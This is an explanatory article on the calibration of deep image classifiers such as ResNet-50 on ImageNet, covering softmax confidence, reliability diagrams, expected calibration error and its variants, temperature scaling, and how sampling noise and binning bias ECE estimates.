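# Calibration of Deep Image Classifiers: Reliability Diagrams, Expected Calibration Error and the Effect of Stochastic Weights

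## What calibration means for an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image one class from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks that also output a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that people read as the probability that the class is correct. A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the images with a confidence of 0.8 belong to the class it picked.

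Calibration matters when someone acts on a classifier's confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples. A self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its camera network cannot confidently tell whether something blocks the road, and a medical diagnosis system should hand the case to a doctor when its confidence is low. Both rules need a confidence threshold, which will not work as its designer intended if the confidence is badly calibrated.

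### ImageNet and the ResNet family

ImageNet is the standard test bed for classifiers of everyday photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version with 1,000 classes, whose list has not changed since 2012. It has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images. Some classes are very similar, such as the 120 breeds of dog. Every image has a single label, so if a photograph shows two listed objects, only one counts as the right answer. Paid online workers checked the labels, and when the organisers rechecked 1,500 test images, they found 5 errors. The test labels are not public, so researchers typically evaluate on the validation images instead (*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset*, 2024).

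*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced residual networks, or ResNets, to fix a problem with deep networks. Past a certain depth, adding layers made a network less accurate, even on its training images. A plain 34-layer network misclassified 28.54% of the ImageNet validation images, against 27.94% for an 18-layer one. ResNets add a shortcut around each small block of layers, so that a block that would otherwise output F(x) for an input x outputs F(x) + x. If a block isn't useful, training only has to push F(x) towards zero for the input to pass through nearly unchanged. With shortcuts, the error of the 34-layer network fell to 25.03%. The ImageNet versions have 18 to 152 layers, and the number in a name such as ResNet-50 is the number of layers.

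A classifier's behaviour depends on both its architecture and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The name "ResNet-50" specifies only the architecture, which has about 25.6 million weights. The documentation for *resnet50*, a ready-made version in the popular software library PyTorch, lists two sets of weights from different training recipes. One classifies 76.13% of the ImageNet validation images correctly and the other 80.858%. Two studies of "ResNet-50 on ImageNet" may therefore be measuring rather different classifiers.

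### From a photograph to a confidence

The documentation of Keras, a deep learning library, includes an example that classifies a photograph, elephant.jpg, with a ResNet-50. The code first resizes the picture to 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 numbers. The network's layers turn these into 2,048 grids of 7 by 7 values, and averaging each grid leaves 2,048 numbers that summarise the picture. The last layer combines them into 1,000 raw scores, called logits, one for each class.

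Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: it takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. For class k with logit zₖ,

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The results are all positive and add up to one. For the elephant picture, the three largest are Indian elephant at 0.827, tusker at 0.112 and African elephant at 0.061, while the other 997 classes share roughly 0.00014. The top class is Indian elephant and the confidence is 0.827.

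Keras does not print the logits, but we can calculate the gaps between them from the probabilities. The logarithm of 0.827/0.112 is about 2.0, so the logit for Indian elephant is about 2.0 higher than the one for tusker. The same calculation shows that it is 2.6 higher than the one for African elephant. Only the gaps matter, because adding the same amount to every logit cancels out in the softmax fraction. Logits of 2.0, 0 and −0.6, with all the others far lower, would give almost the same probabilities.

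Softmax turns any 1,000 numbers into positive values that sum to 1, so an output of 0.827 need not match how often the classifier is right. Whether it is right on 83% of the images where it reports 0.83 is an empirical question that takes many labelled images to answer.

### Calibration and accuracy

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

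Here Y is the true class, Ŷ the top class and P̂ the confidence. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated, a fraction p of the images with confidence p are classified correctly. They add that no practical classifier achieves this, and that no finite set of images allows an exact check, because confidence varies continuously and hardly any two images share the same value. Reliability diagrams and the expected calibration error (ECE) therefore group images of similar confidence into bins to estimate calibration.

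Calibration is a separate property from accuracy. Suppose classifiers A and B each classify 800 of the same 1,000 images correctly. A has a confidence of 0.95 on every image. B has a confidence of 0.90 on 600 images, of which it gets 540 right, and 0.65 on the other 400, of which it gets 260 right. Both have an accuracy of 0.80, but only B is calibrated. A is overconfident, meaning that its confidence is higher than its accuracy. If its confidence had been 0.70 on every image, it would have been underconfident. A single network can be overconfident in one range of confidence and underconfident in another, and these errors can cancel out when one compares only average confidence with overall accuracy.

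This definition concerns only the top class, and *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) describes it as the weakest of the usual notions of calibration. The strongest requires the whole list of predicted probabilities to match how often each class occurs among images that receive that list. This is notoriously hard to estimate and may be stricter than anyone needs. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) addresses another problem with the top-class definition, which is that it averages over the classes the network picks. Suppose the network labels half the images with confidence 0.6 "tusker" and is right 30% of the time, and labels the other half "Indian elephant" and is right 90% of the time. Its average accuracy is 60%, so it meets the definition at this confidence, yet 0.6 is wrong for both groups once the predicted class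 is known. The usual ECE nevertheless measures top-class calibration.

### Two scores that reward more than calibration

A classifier can also be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell easy images from hard ones. For example, suppose a classifier gives each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes a probability of 0.001 and always breaks the tie in favour of goldfish. It is right on 50 of the 50,000 validation images, a proportion of 0.001, so it is perfectly calibrated but useless. Weather forecasters have long known of an equivalent problem. Forecasts that repeat the historical average are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, meaning that they spread their probability too widely (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*).

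For this reason papers usually report two further scores, and lower is better for both. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the natural logarithm of the predicted probability of the true class, averaged over the images. If the elephant picture's true label is Indian elephant, it contributes −ln 0.827 = 0.19. If the label is tusker, it contributes −ln 0.112 = 2.19. The penalty grows without limit as the probability of the true class approaches zero, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average.

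The Brier score is the sum, over all classes, of the squared difference between each class's probability and the truth (1 for the true class, 0 for the rest). Averaged over images, it lies between 0 and 2. Brier (1950) proposed it for the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by reporting something other than what they thought. With Indian elephant as the true label, the picture scores (1 − 0.827)² + 0.112² + 0.061² = 0.046. With tusker as the true label, it scores 1.475. In Brier's own example, it rained on three of ten occasions and the ten forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster who gave a 0.3 chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42.

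Gneiting and Raftery show that both scores are strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. Comparing A and B with a third classifier, C, shows the effect. C is also right on 800 of the 1,000 images and has a confidence of 0.80 on all of them. The scores below use only two outcomes, "top class right" and "top class wrong", to keep the arithmetic simple.

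| Classifier | Confidence | Accuracy | Calibrated | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 on all images | 0.80 | no | 0.365 | 0.640 |
| B | 0.90 on 600, 0.65 on 400 | 0.80 | yes | 0.290 | 0.454 |
| C | 0.80 on all images | 0.80 | yes | 0.320 | 0.500 |

C scores better than A because its confidence matches its accuracy, and B scores better than C because it also separates the answers that are more likely to be correct from those that are less likely. Such scores combine these properties, so we cannot tell from a lower NLL alone whether it comes from better calibration, higher accuracy or sharper separation.

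### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair for a miscalibrated network leaves all its weights alone. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Higher values shrink the gaps between logits, and as T grows, the probability of each of the K classes moves towards 1/K. Values below 1 widen the gaps and push the confidence towards 1. With just the three elephant logits (2.0, 0 and −0.6), T = 2 lowers the confidence from 0.83 to 0.61, and T = 0.5 raises it to 0.98.

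Temperature scaling divides the logits by a positive number, which keeps them in the same order, and softmax preserves that order. The top class therefore stays the same and accuracy cannot change, which makes temperature scaling a convenient baseline for comparing other methods.

Guo and colleagues choose T by minimising the NLL on held-out images. For ImageNet, they split the 50,000 validation images in half, fitting on 25,000 and testing on the rest. For the elephant logits, increasing T from 1 to 2 raises the NLL by about 0.30 if the true class is Indian elephant and lowers it by about 0.70 if it is tusker. If those were the only two possibilities, T = 2 would give a lower average NLL than T = 1 once the answer was tusker more than about 30% of the time. An overconfident network is wrong more often than its probabilities imply, so its fitted T is above 1.

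### Random weights and averaged predictions

An ordinary trained network has one fixed value for each weight, so the same image always produces the same logits. With stochastic weights, each weight comes from a probability distribution. One draws a complete set of weights, computes the class probabilities for the image, and repeats this with fresh draws. The mean of those probabilities for each class is the model average, and its largest entry is the new confidence. This confidence is lower than the average confidence of the individual draws when they disagree about the top class. In the Bayesian version, the distribution is a posterior, which describes which weights are plausible given the training data. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a network with 25 million weights, so every practical method uses an approximation. The model average differs from the output of the mean network,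 the single network one gets by averaging the weights themselves, because the probabilities are not a linear function of the weights.

### Two meanings of "out-of-distribution"

Good calibration on ImageNet's validation images is weak evidence of good calibration on other kinds of images, which papers test as "out-of-distribution". Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, call the task of detecting such images "notoriously ill-defined" because "out-of-distribution" covers two different situations.

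Shifted images show classes the network has learned but look different from the training images (covariate shift). Examples for ImageNet are ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise and other corruptions to the validation photographs, and ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings. Unknown-class images show something outside the classes the network has learned (semantic shift). Yang and colleagues built a set of 31,807 such images from 637 classes outside ImageNet's 1,000. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates semantic shift with a system that encounters a bicycle for the first time, and covariate shift with a system that has to work at night. An image can differ in both ways at once, and studies still group the two together. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C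 and on sets of unknown classes as two kinds of out-of-distribution data.

A blurred image of a goldfish still has a correct label, so confidence can be compared with accuracy as before. If an image belongs to none of the network's 1,000 classes, every answer is wrong and accuracy is zero. The 1,000 probabilities must add up to one, so confidence is always at least 0.001 and the network is always overconfident. It is still useful to know whether confidence is lower on these images than on images of known classes, which researchers measure with detection scores rather than ECE.

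Some researchers hold that a classifier should cope with every shift and that detectors should flag only new classes. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues instead that some shifts damage an image so badly that the task stops making sense, even though the list of classes is the same. A calibrated classifier would handle much of this range of damage by itself, because its confidence would fall with its accuracy as the damage grew. It can also be unclear which classes count as unknown. Yang and colleagues found that ImageNet-O, an earlier collection of supposedly unknown classes, included pastry dough, although "dough" is one of the 1,000 known classes.

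## How a reliability diagram and ECE are computed

Reliability diagrams and ECE use only the classifier's confidence on each test image and whether its top class was correct. For the elephant photograph from the Keras example, they use the confidence of 0.827 and a 1 if the label is Indian elephant or a 0 otherwise, but not the other 999 probabilities.

### The procedure

1. Run the classifier on n labelled images that played no part in its training. For each image i, record the confidence p̂ᵢ and a value aᵢ, which is 1 if the top class matches the label and 0 if it does not.
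2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into M bins of equal width. Bin m covers confidences above (m − 1)/M, up to and including m/M. Put each image into the bin that contains its confidence.
3. For each bin Bₘ that contains any images, calculate the accuracy acc(Bₘ), which is the mean of the aᵢ, and the mean confidence conf(Bₘ), which is the mean of the p̂ᵢ.
4. Plot accuracy against confidence, one bar or point per bin, and draw the diagonal on which the two are equal. This is the reliability diagram.
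5. Multiply the absolute gap in each bin by the bin's share of the images, and add up the results. This is the ECE:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|,

where |Bₘ| is the number of images in bin m. Empty bins add nothing. With 15 bins, a common choice, the elephant photograph falls into bin 13, which runs from 0.8 to 0.867.

Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht proposed ECE in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015) for predictions with two possible outcomes. They sorted the predictions into ten bins and compared the mean predicted probability in each bin with the fraction of positive outcomes. For example, a 0.1 forecast of rain goes in a low bin and is well calibrated if it rains after a tenth of such forecasts. In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019), Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues point out that this description doesn't specify where the bin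 boundaries lie or how to handle more than two classes. Guo and colleagues settled both questions by using equal-width bins and only the top class's probability, and "ECE" without further detail usually refers to their version.

The formula uses the mean confidence of the images in a bin, which can differ from the bin's midpoint. With 15 bins, the top bin runs from 0.933 to 1 and has its midpoint at 0.967. If the images in it have a mean confidence of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.967, the gap is 0.023. A diagram that places the bar at the midpoint would show the top of the bar on the diagonal.

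### A worked example

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 images and only ever gives three values of confidence.

| Confidence | Images | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share of images × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 200 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 198 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.027 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 450 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.062, and the largest gap is 0.09. The result here is the same with 10 or 15 bins, because the three groups fall in separate bins either way.

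In this case, the ECE can also be computed as mean confidence minus accuracy. The classifier's mean confidence is 0.2 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.810. It is right on 748 images, so its accuracy is 0.748, and the difference is again 0.062. The two methods agree because the classifier is overconfident in all three bins. When every gap has the same sign, the gaps don't cancel in the weighted sum, so the ECE equals the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy.

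Suppose the classifier is right on 140 of the 200 images in the first bin instead of 100. Its accuracy there is 0.70, so it is underconfident by 0.15, and the ECE rises to 0.030 + 0.027 + 0.025 = 0.082. Overall accuracy also rises, to 0.788, so its difference from mean confidence shrinks to 0.022. The underconfidence in the first bin offsets most of the overconfidence in the other two when we compare the averages, but not in the ECE, which adds the absolute differences.

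In general, ECE is never smaller than the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy, because the absolute value of a sum cannot exceed the sum of the absolute values:

|mean confidence − accuracy| = |Σₘ (|Bₘ|/n)(conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ))| ≤ ECE.

For any set of bins, a classifier's ECE is at least the absolute difference between its accuracy and its mean confidence. If the ECE equals this difference, no bin is overconfident while another is underconfident.

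### Reading the diagram and the histogram

In a standard reliability diagram, a bar that ends below the diagonal means overconfidence, and one that ends above it means underconfidence. In the original example, the bars reach 0.50, 0.66 and 0.90 at confidences of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, so all three fall short. The middle bar has the largest gap, but it adds only slightly more to the ECE than the bar on the right because it represents 300 images rather than 500.

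Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram does not show how many images each bar represents, so they print a confidence histogram above it that shows the share of images in each bin. In the example, the histogram's bars would have heights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The two plots are read together because a large gap adds little to the ECE if its bin holds only a small share of the images.

Comparing the histogram's mean with the accuracy is also a quick check for overall overconfidence. Guo and colleagues did this for two networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The mean confidence of LeNet, a five-layer network from the 1990s, was close to its accuracy. The mean confidence of a 110-layer ResNet was far higher than its accuracy, even though the ResNet was the more accurate of the two. As in the worked example, the ECE is at least the distance between the mean confidence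 and the accuracy.

In *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) split the test images into 20 bins and plot confidence minus accuracy, instead of accuracy alone, against confidence. A calibrated classifier then follows a horizontal line at zero. Overconfident bins lie above this line, whereas in the standard diagram they lie below the diagonal. The worked example would give points at +0.05, +0.09 and +0.05. Small gaps are easier to see in this version because the vertical axis no longer has to run from 0 to 1. Papers on stochastic weights use both versions, so it helps to check the axis label before deciding whether a network is overconfident or underconfident.

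### Equal-width and equal-mass bins

ImageNet classifiers give many images a confidence close to 1, so most images fall in the top one or two equal-width bins. This happens partly because training can lower the NLL further by raising the network's confidence on images it already classifies correctly. Many test photographs are also easy, with one object that doesn't look like any other class.

Softmax maps a wide range of logits to a narrow range of confidence. If all but two classes have negligible probability, a top logit that leads by 2.64 gives a confidence of 0.933, which is the lower edge of the top bin with 15 bins. A lead of 5 gives 0.993 and a lead of 10 gives 0.99995. All leads above 2.64 therefore fall in one bin, while smaller leads are spread over seven. Nixon and colleagues note that with the usual 10 to 20 bins, one or two bins typically account for most of the ECE.

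Equal-mass bins avoid this crowding. One sorts the images by confidence and splits the list into M groups of equal size. With 25,000 images and 15 bins, each bin holds about 1,667 images. Every bin then has a weight of 1/M, so the ECE is the average of the gaps. The bins are narrow where the classifier gives many confidences and wide where it gives few, so the diagram of an ImageNet network shows fine detail near 1 and less detail at low confidence. The bin boundaries also depend on the classifier, so the bars in two networks' diagrams cover different ranges of confidence.

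Opposite errors can cancel out inside either type of bin. In the altered example, where the first group has an accuracy of 0.70, sorting the images into two equal-mass bins of 500 puts the underconfident first group and the overconfident second group together in the lower bin. That bin has a mean confidence of 0.67 and an accuracy of 0.676, so its gap is only 0.006. The ECE falls from 0.082 to 0.028, although the predictions are the same. More bins would separate the groups, but each bin would hold fewer images, making its measured accuracy noisier.

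Nixon and colleagues ranked several recalibration methods on a network for CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photographs, and varied the number of bins from 10 to 50. The rankings changed much less with equal-mass bins than with equal-width ones.

ECE computed with equal-mass bins is commonly called AdaECE, for "adaptive", as in *Socrates Loss* (Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues, 2026). Other papers use the term "quantile bins". Nixon and colleagues' "adaptive calibration error" also uses equal-mass bins, but it averages over the probabilities of all classes, so its values are not comparable with AdaECE.

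### Maximum, root-mean-square and class-wise error

The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin:

MCE = maxₘ |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|.

The maximum calibration error (MCE) is 0.09 in the worked example. Naeini and colleagues introduced it together with ECE, and Guo and colleagues recommend it for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters more than the average. However, a nearly empty bin can determine the MCE. If we add five images with a confidence of 0.45 to the example and the classifier gets one of them right, the MCE rises from 0.09 to 0.25, while the ECE rises only from 0.062 to 0.063.

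This also happens in practice. After recalibrating a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with Naeini and colleagues' binning method, Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.0054 and an MCE of 0.7264. ECE weights each bin's gap by its share of the images, so the worst bin can hold at most 0.0054/0.7264, or about 0.7%, of the test images. Guo and colleagues caution that MCE seems very sensitive to the choice of bins. A high MCE seems to be little more than a reason to look at the diagram.

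The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

RMS error = √( Σₘ (|Bₘ|/n) · (acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ))² ).

Squaring gives large gaps more weight. For the same bins, the RMS error is never below the ECE, and the two are equal only when all the gaps have the same size. In the example, the RMS error is 0.065 and the ECE is 0.062. Some analyses leave out the square root, including a proof in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021). Without the square root, the example would score 0.0042. Papers also call ECE the L1 error and the RMS version the L2 error.

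Class-wise calibration error computes the error for each class separately and then averages over the classes. This addresses the weakness of top-class calibration shown by the tusker example. The ECE there is zero because confidence and overall accuracy are both 0.6, but the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 for each of the two predicted classes, so the average gap is also 0.3.

The more common class-wise definition uses every probability, not just the top one. For each class k, one sorts all the images into bins by their probability for class k. In each bin, one compares the mean of that probability with the fraction of images whose true label is k. The elephant photograph thus enters 1,000 separate calculations, with 0.827 in the one for Indian elephant and 0.112 in the one for tusker. Nixon and colleagues call the result static calibration error (SCE):

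SCE = (1/K) Σₖ Σₘ (nₘₖ/n) · |acc(m, k) − conf(m, k)|,

where K is the number of classes and nₘₖ the number of images in bin m for class k.

The class-wise error cannot exceed 0.002 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. For any class, the weighted gaps add up to at most the class's mean predicted probability plus its actual frequency. Each of these quantities sums to 1 over all classes, so the total is at most 2 before dividing by 1,000. A class-wise error of 0.0005 may therefore be quite bad. Nixon and colleagues suggest counting only probabilities above a threshold such as 0.01, because the many near-zero probabilities otherwise dilute the result.

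Other class-wise versions produce much larger values than ECE. In one ImageNet comparison, Nixon and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.0669. When they computed the error class by class and changed nothing else, the same predictions scored 0.2237. Some of that increase may be noise, since the validation set has only 50 images per class. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023) defines class-wise errors with both equal-width and equal-mass bins, so the label "class-wise ECE" does not identify a single formula.

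### Measuring calibration on ImageNet

Researchers must split ImageNet's validation images, using some to fit the temperature and the rest to measure ECE. If the two sets overlap, the measured ECE will be lower than it would be on new images. The risk is small for a single temperature and grows with the number of fitted values. Guo and colleagues also tried to fit a full matrix that mixes the logits. This matrix needs a million values for 1,000 classes, and the fit failed to converge on ImageNet.

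*Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023), for example, still uses their even split of the validation images. Minderer and colleagues instead fit the temperature on a random 20% of the images, which leaves more for testing. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) uses a three-way split, with a separate set of images for choosing the bins.

| Study | Images for recalibration | Images for testing | Bins for ECE |
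|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 25,000 | 25,000 | 15, equal width |
| *Calibration of Neural Networks* | 25,000 | 25,000 | 15 |
| Minderer and colleagues | 10,000 | 40,000 | 100, equal mass |
| *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* | 20,000 | 25,000 | chosen on another 5,000 |

Tests on altered images should also exclude copies of any photograph used to set the temperature, because a blurred ImageNet-C copy of such a photograph is not really new. Minderer and colleagues leave out all copies of the 10,000 images they used for fitting.

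Recalibration does not change the network, so one can compute the logits once and store them. For ImageNet, these are 50 million numbers, or about 200 megabytes at four bytes each. *Invertible Logits Transformation for Accuracy-Preserving Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (2026) does this for a pretrained ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, so every method it compares starts from the same outputs. A fair comparison also uses the same held-out images for every method. *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) does so when comparing temperature scaling with methods that use a distribution over the weights.

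The choice of what to minimise when fitting the temperature also matters, because the temperature with the lowest NLL need not have the lowest ECE. For ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, *The Calibration Channel Determines the Bayes-Error Proxy* (2026) reports temperatures of 1.33 to 1.39 for the lowest NLL and about 1.25 for the lowest ECE. A temperature chosen by ECE has an advantage when scored by ECE. Nixon and colleagues fitted temperatures on ImageNet to many calibration measures and scored them all by standard ECE, which uses equal-width bins. Temperatures fitted to measures with equal-width bins had an average ECE of 0.0322, compared with 0.0480 for those fitted to measures with equal-mass bins. Fitting by NLL, as Guo and colleagues do, avoids favouring one kind of bin.

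For an ECE to be comparable with another paper's, readers need to know the following:

- the exact weights, since one architecture can come with several sets
- the test images, and whether the figure is from before or after temperature scaling
- the images and the objective used to fit the temperature
- the number and type of bins, and whether the gaps are absolute or squared
- whether the measure covers the top class or all classes
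- the unit, because many papers print percentages, so that 3.48 means 0.0348.

The bins are the easiest detail to overlook. *Calibration of Neural Networks* uses 15 bins for its ECE but 10 for its diagrams, so a reader cannot recover the ECE from the bars. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) makes the binning explicit by including the bin type and the number of bins in the name of each measure. *Calibration in One Go* (2026) reports ECE for 10, 15, 100 and 500 bins, along with RMS and maximum errors, so readers can see whether one method beats another at every setting or only at some.

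Every ECE should be reported with accuracy, and with NLL and the Brier score, which need no bins. It also helps to repeat runs, as Wieczorek and colleagues do when they give standard errors over five random seeds for their ResNet-50 results. There is no agreed ECE below which a classifier counts as calibrated. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues accept anything under 0.10 for less critical tasks, but add that the right limit depends on how much risk the user can tolerate. The classifier in the worked example meets the 0.10 limit, although it is wrong on one in ten of the images to which it gives a confidence of 0.95.

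## How far an ECE figure can be trusted

The ECE from a finite set of test images only estimates a classifier's true calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy measured with unlimited images and no bins. Chance variation in the test images raises the estimate, while grouping different confidences into one bin lowers it. ECE also ignores most of the classifier's output and treats every test label as correct.

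### Sampling noise

Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated and one bin holds m images, each of which it classifies correctly with probability p. The bin's accuracy varies around p from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/m). The measured gap between accuracy and confidence is therefore almost never zero, even though the true gap is zero. ECE takes the absolute value of each bin's gap, so a chance excess in one bin can't offset a chance shortfall in another.

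If m is large, the measured gap roughly follows a normal distribution with mean zero. The mean absolute value of such a variable is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. The average gap in the bin is therefore about

√(2/π) · √(p(1 − p)/m).

With M equal-mass bins, each bin holds m = n/M predictions and the ECE is the plain average of the gaps, so the same expression gives the ECE of a perfectly calibrated classifier. The table uses p(1 − p) = 0.15, or an accuracy of about 0.82.

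| Test images | Noise floor, 15 bins | Noise floor, 100 bins |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.038 | 0.098 |
| 5,000 | 0.017 | 0.044 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.031 |
| 25,000 | 0.008 | 0.020 |
| 50,000 | 0.005 | 0.014 |

The real floor is somewhat lower for a classifier that is right on nearly all images in most of its bins, because p(1 − p) is only about 0.02 at p = 0.98. In *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) prove that the binned error of a perfectly calibrated classifier never falls to zero, even as the test set grows, if the bins narrow so that the number of images per bin stays limited.

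This noise adds little to the average ECE when the true gaps are large, because the measured gaps then rarely change sign and the chance errors average out. With 1,000 images in 15 equal-mass bins and p(1 − p) = 0.15 throughout, the average ECE is about 0.082 if every bin has a true gap of 0.08. If every gap is 0.02, it is about 0.041, barely above the 0.038 of a perfectly calibrated classifier. A recalibration method that reduces the true error from 0.08 to 0.02 would therefore appear to reduce it by 0.041 instead of 0.06.

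Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, found this pattern in simulations and with real recalibration methods. The estimated ECE fell as the test set grew, fastest for well-calibrated models. They recommend measuring the effect of recalibration with the Brier score instead. This score adds a squared calibration error over all classes to a term for how well the predictions separate the images. Temperature scaling is reversible, so it discards no information and leaves the second term unchanged. Any fall in the expected Brier score therefore comes from a fall in calibration error, and measuring it requires no bins. In their tests, estimates based on the square root of the Brier score stayed stable at every test set size.

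Detecting a small miscalibration also takes many images. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated classifiers with confidences spread evenly between 0 and 1. They needed more than 10,000 images to detect an error of 0.02, and with fewer than 500 images they could reliably detect only errors above 0.10. They also question training methods that minimise calibration error on small batches. For a batch of 128 images and 15 bins, the formula above gives a floor of about 0.1.

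### Subtracting the noise

*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* recommends a correction that meteorologists developed for the squared calibration error:

1. In each bin, square the gap between accuracy and mean confidence.
2. Subtract acc(1 − acc)/(m − 1), which estimates how much of the squared gap comes from chance.
3. Weight each result by the bin's share of the images and add them up. The square root of the total is a debiased root-mean-square error.

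Suppose a bin holds 100 images with a confidence of 0.80, and the classifier gets 86 right. The squared gap is 0.0036 and the correction is 0.0012, which leaves 0.0024. If the classifier gets 82 right, the squared gap is 0.0004 and the correction is 0.0015, which leaves a negative result. Negative values let chance errors cancel across bins. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* proves that, with this correction, the number of images needed for a given relative precision grows roughly with the square root of the number of bins rather than in proportion to the number of bins.

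The ordinary ECE uses absolute gaps, for which there is no such simple formula, so the paper uses a simulation instead. The simulation replaces each bin's accuracy with a random draw from a normal distribution centred on the measured accuracy, with variance acc(1 − acc)/m, and recomputes the ECE. It repeats this many times, then subtracts the average increase from the original ECE.

This correction removes only part of the floor. For a perfectly calibrated classifier, the simulated accuracies contain both the original noise and the added noise, so the simulated ECE averages about √2 times the floor. Subtracting the increase from the original ECE leaves about 59% of the floor (2 − √2). With 1,000 images and 15 bins, the corrected ECE would still average about 0.022.

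The correction nevertheless improved the estimates on ImageNet. The test used VGG16, an older network without shortcut connections, and treated the binned ECE on 47,000 validation images as the true value. Across 1,000 smaller random samples, the corrected ECE was much closer to this value than the uncorrected ECE, especially with few images or 100 bins. Because the reference value was also binned, the test could not detect errors that binning hides.

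### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Suppose half the images in a bin have a confidence of 0.91 and an accuracy of 0.99, and the other half have a confidence of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.91. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so it shows no gap, although every confidence is off by 0.08. If these are all the test images, the ECE is 0 with 10 equal-width bins. With 15 bins it is 0.08, because a boundary at 0.933 separates the two groups.

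Nixon and colleagues give a more extreme case. A classifier is wrong on all 450 images with a confidence of 0.52 and right on all 550 images with a confidence of 0.58. Its ECE with 10 bins is 0.003.

With unlimited data, binning can only lower the measured calibration error, because averaging within a bin can cancel opposite gaps between confidence and accuracy but cannot create new ones. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* proves this and shows that for any fixed set of bins, some classification problem has a binned error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49.

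To look for the effect on ImageNet, the paper recalibrated VGG16 and measured its root-mean-square error with different numbers of equal-mass bins. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with more bins. But noise can cause a similar rise. With 25,000 images, a perfectly calibrated classifier's uncorrected root-mean-square error would rise from about 0.009 with 15 bins to about 0.024 with 100. The paper's bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the test images, show how much an estimate varies but do not by themselves remove this bias. The true error may therefore be less than double the 15-bin figure.

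One remedy is to change the classifier's output so that errors at different confidences can't cancel within a bin. The paper's "scaling-binning" method first fits a smooth recalibration function, then sorts its outputs into bins and replaces each one with the average for its bin. The classifier then outputs only, say, 100 different confidences, and each can be compared with its accuracy without further averaging. This slightly reduces sharpness. On ImageNet with 100 bins, the method had about a fifth of the calibration error of histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy measured in its bin on held-out images.

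### Choosing the number of bins

More bins reduce cancellation but increase noise. With M bins and n images, if the gap between confidence and accuracy changes smoothly with confidence, the error from cancellation is at most proportional to the bin width, 1/M. The error from noise is proportional to √(M/n). The two errors balance when M is proportional to the cube root of n, which is about 10 for 1,000 images and 37 for 50,000. The theory does not give the constant of proportionality, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

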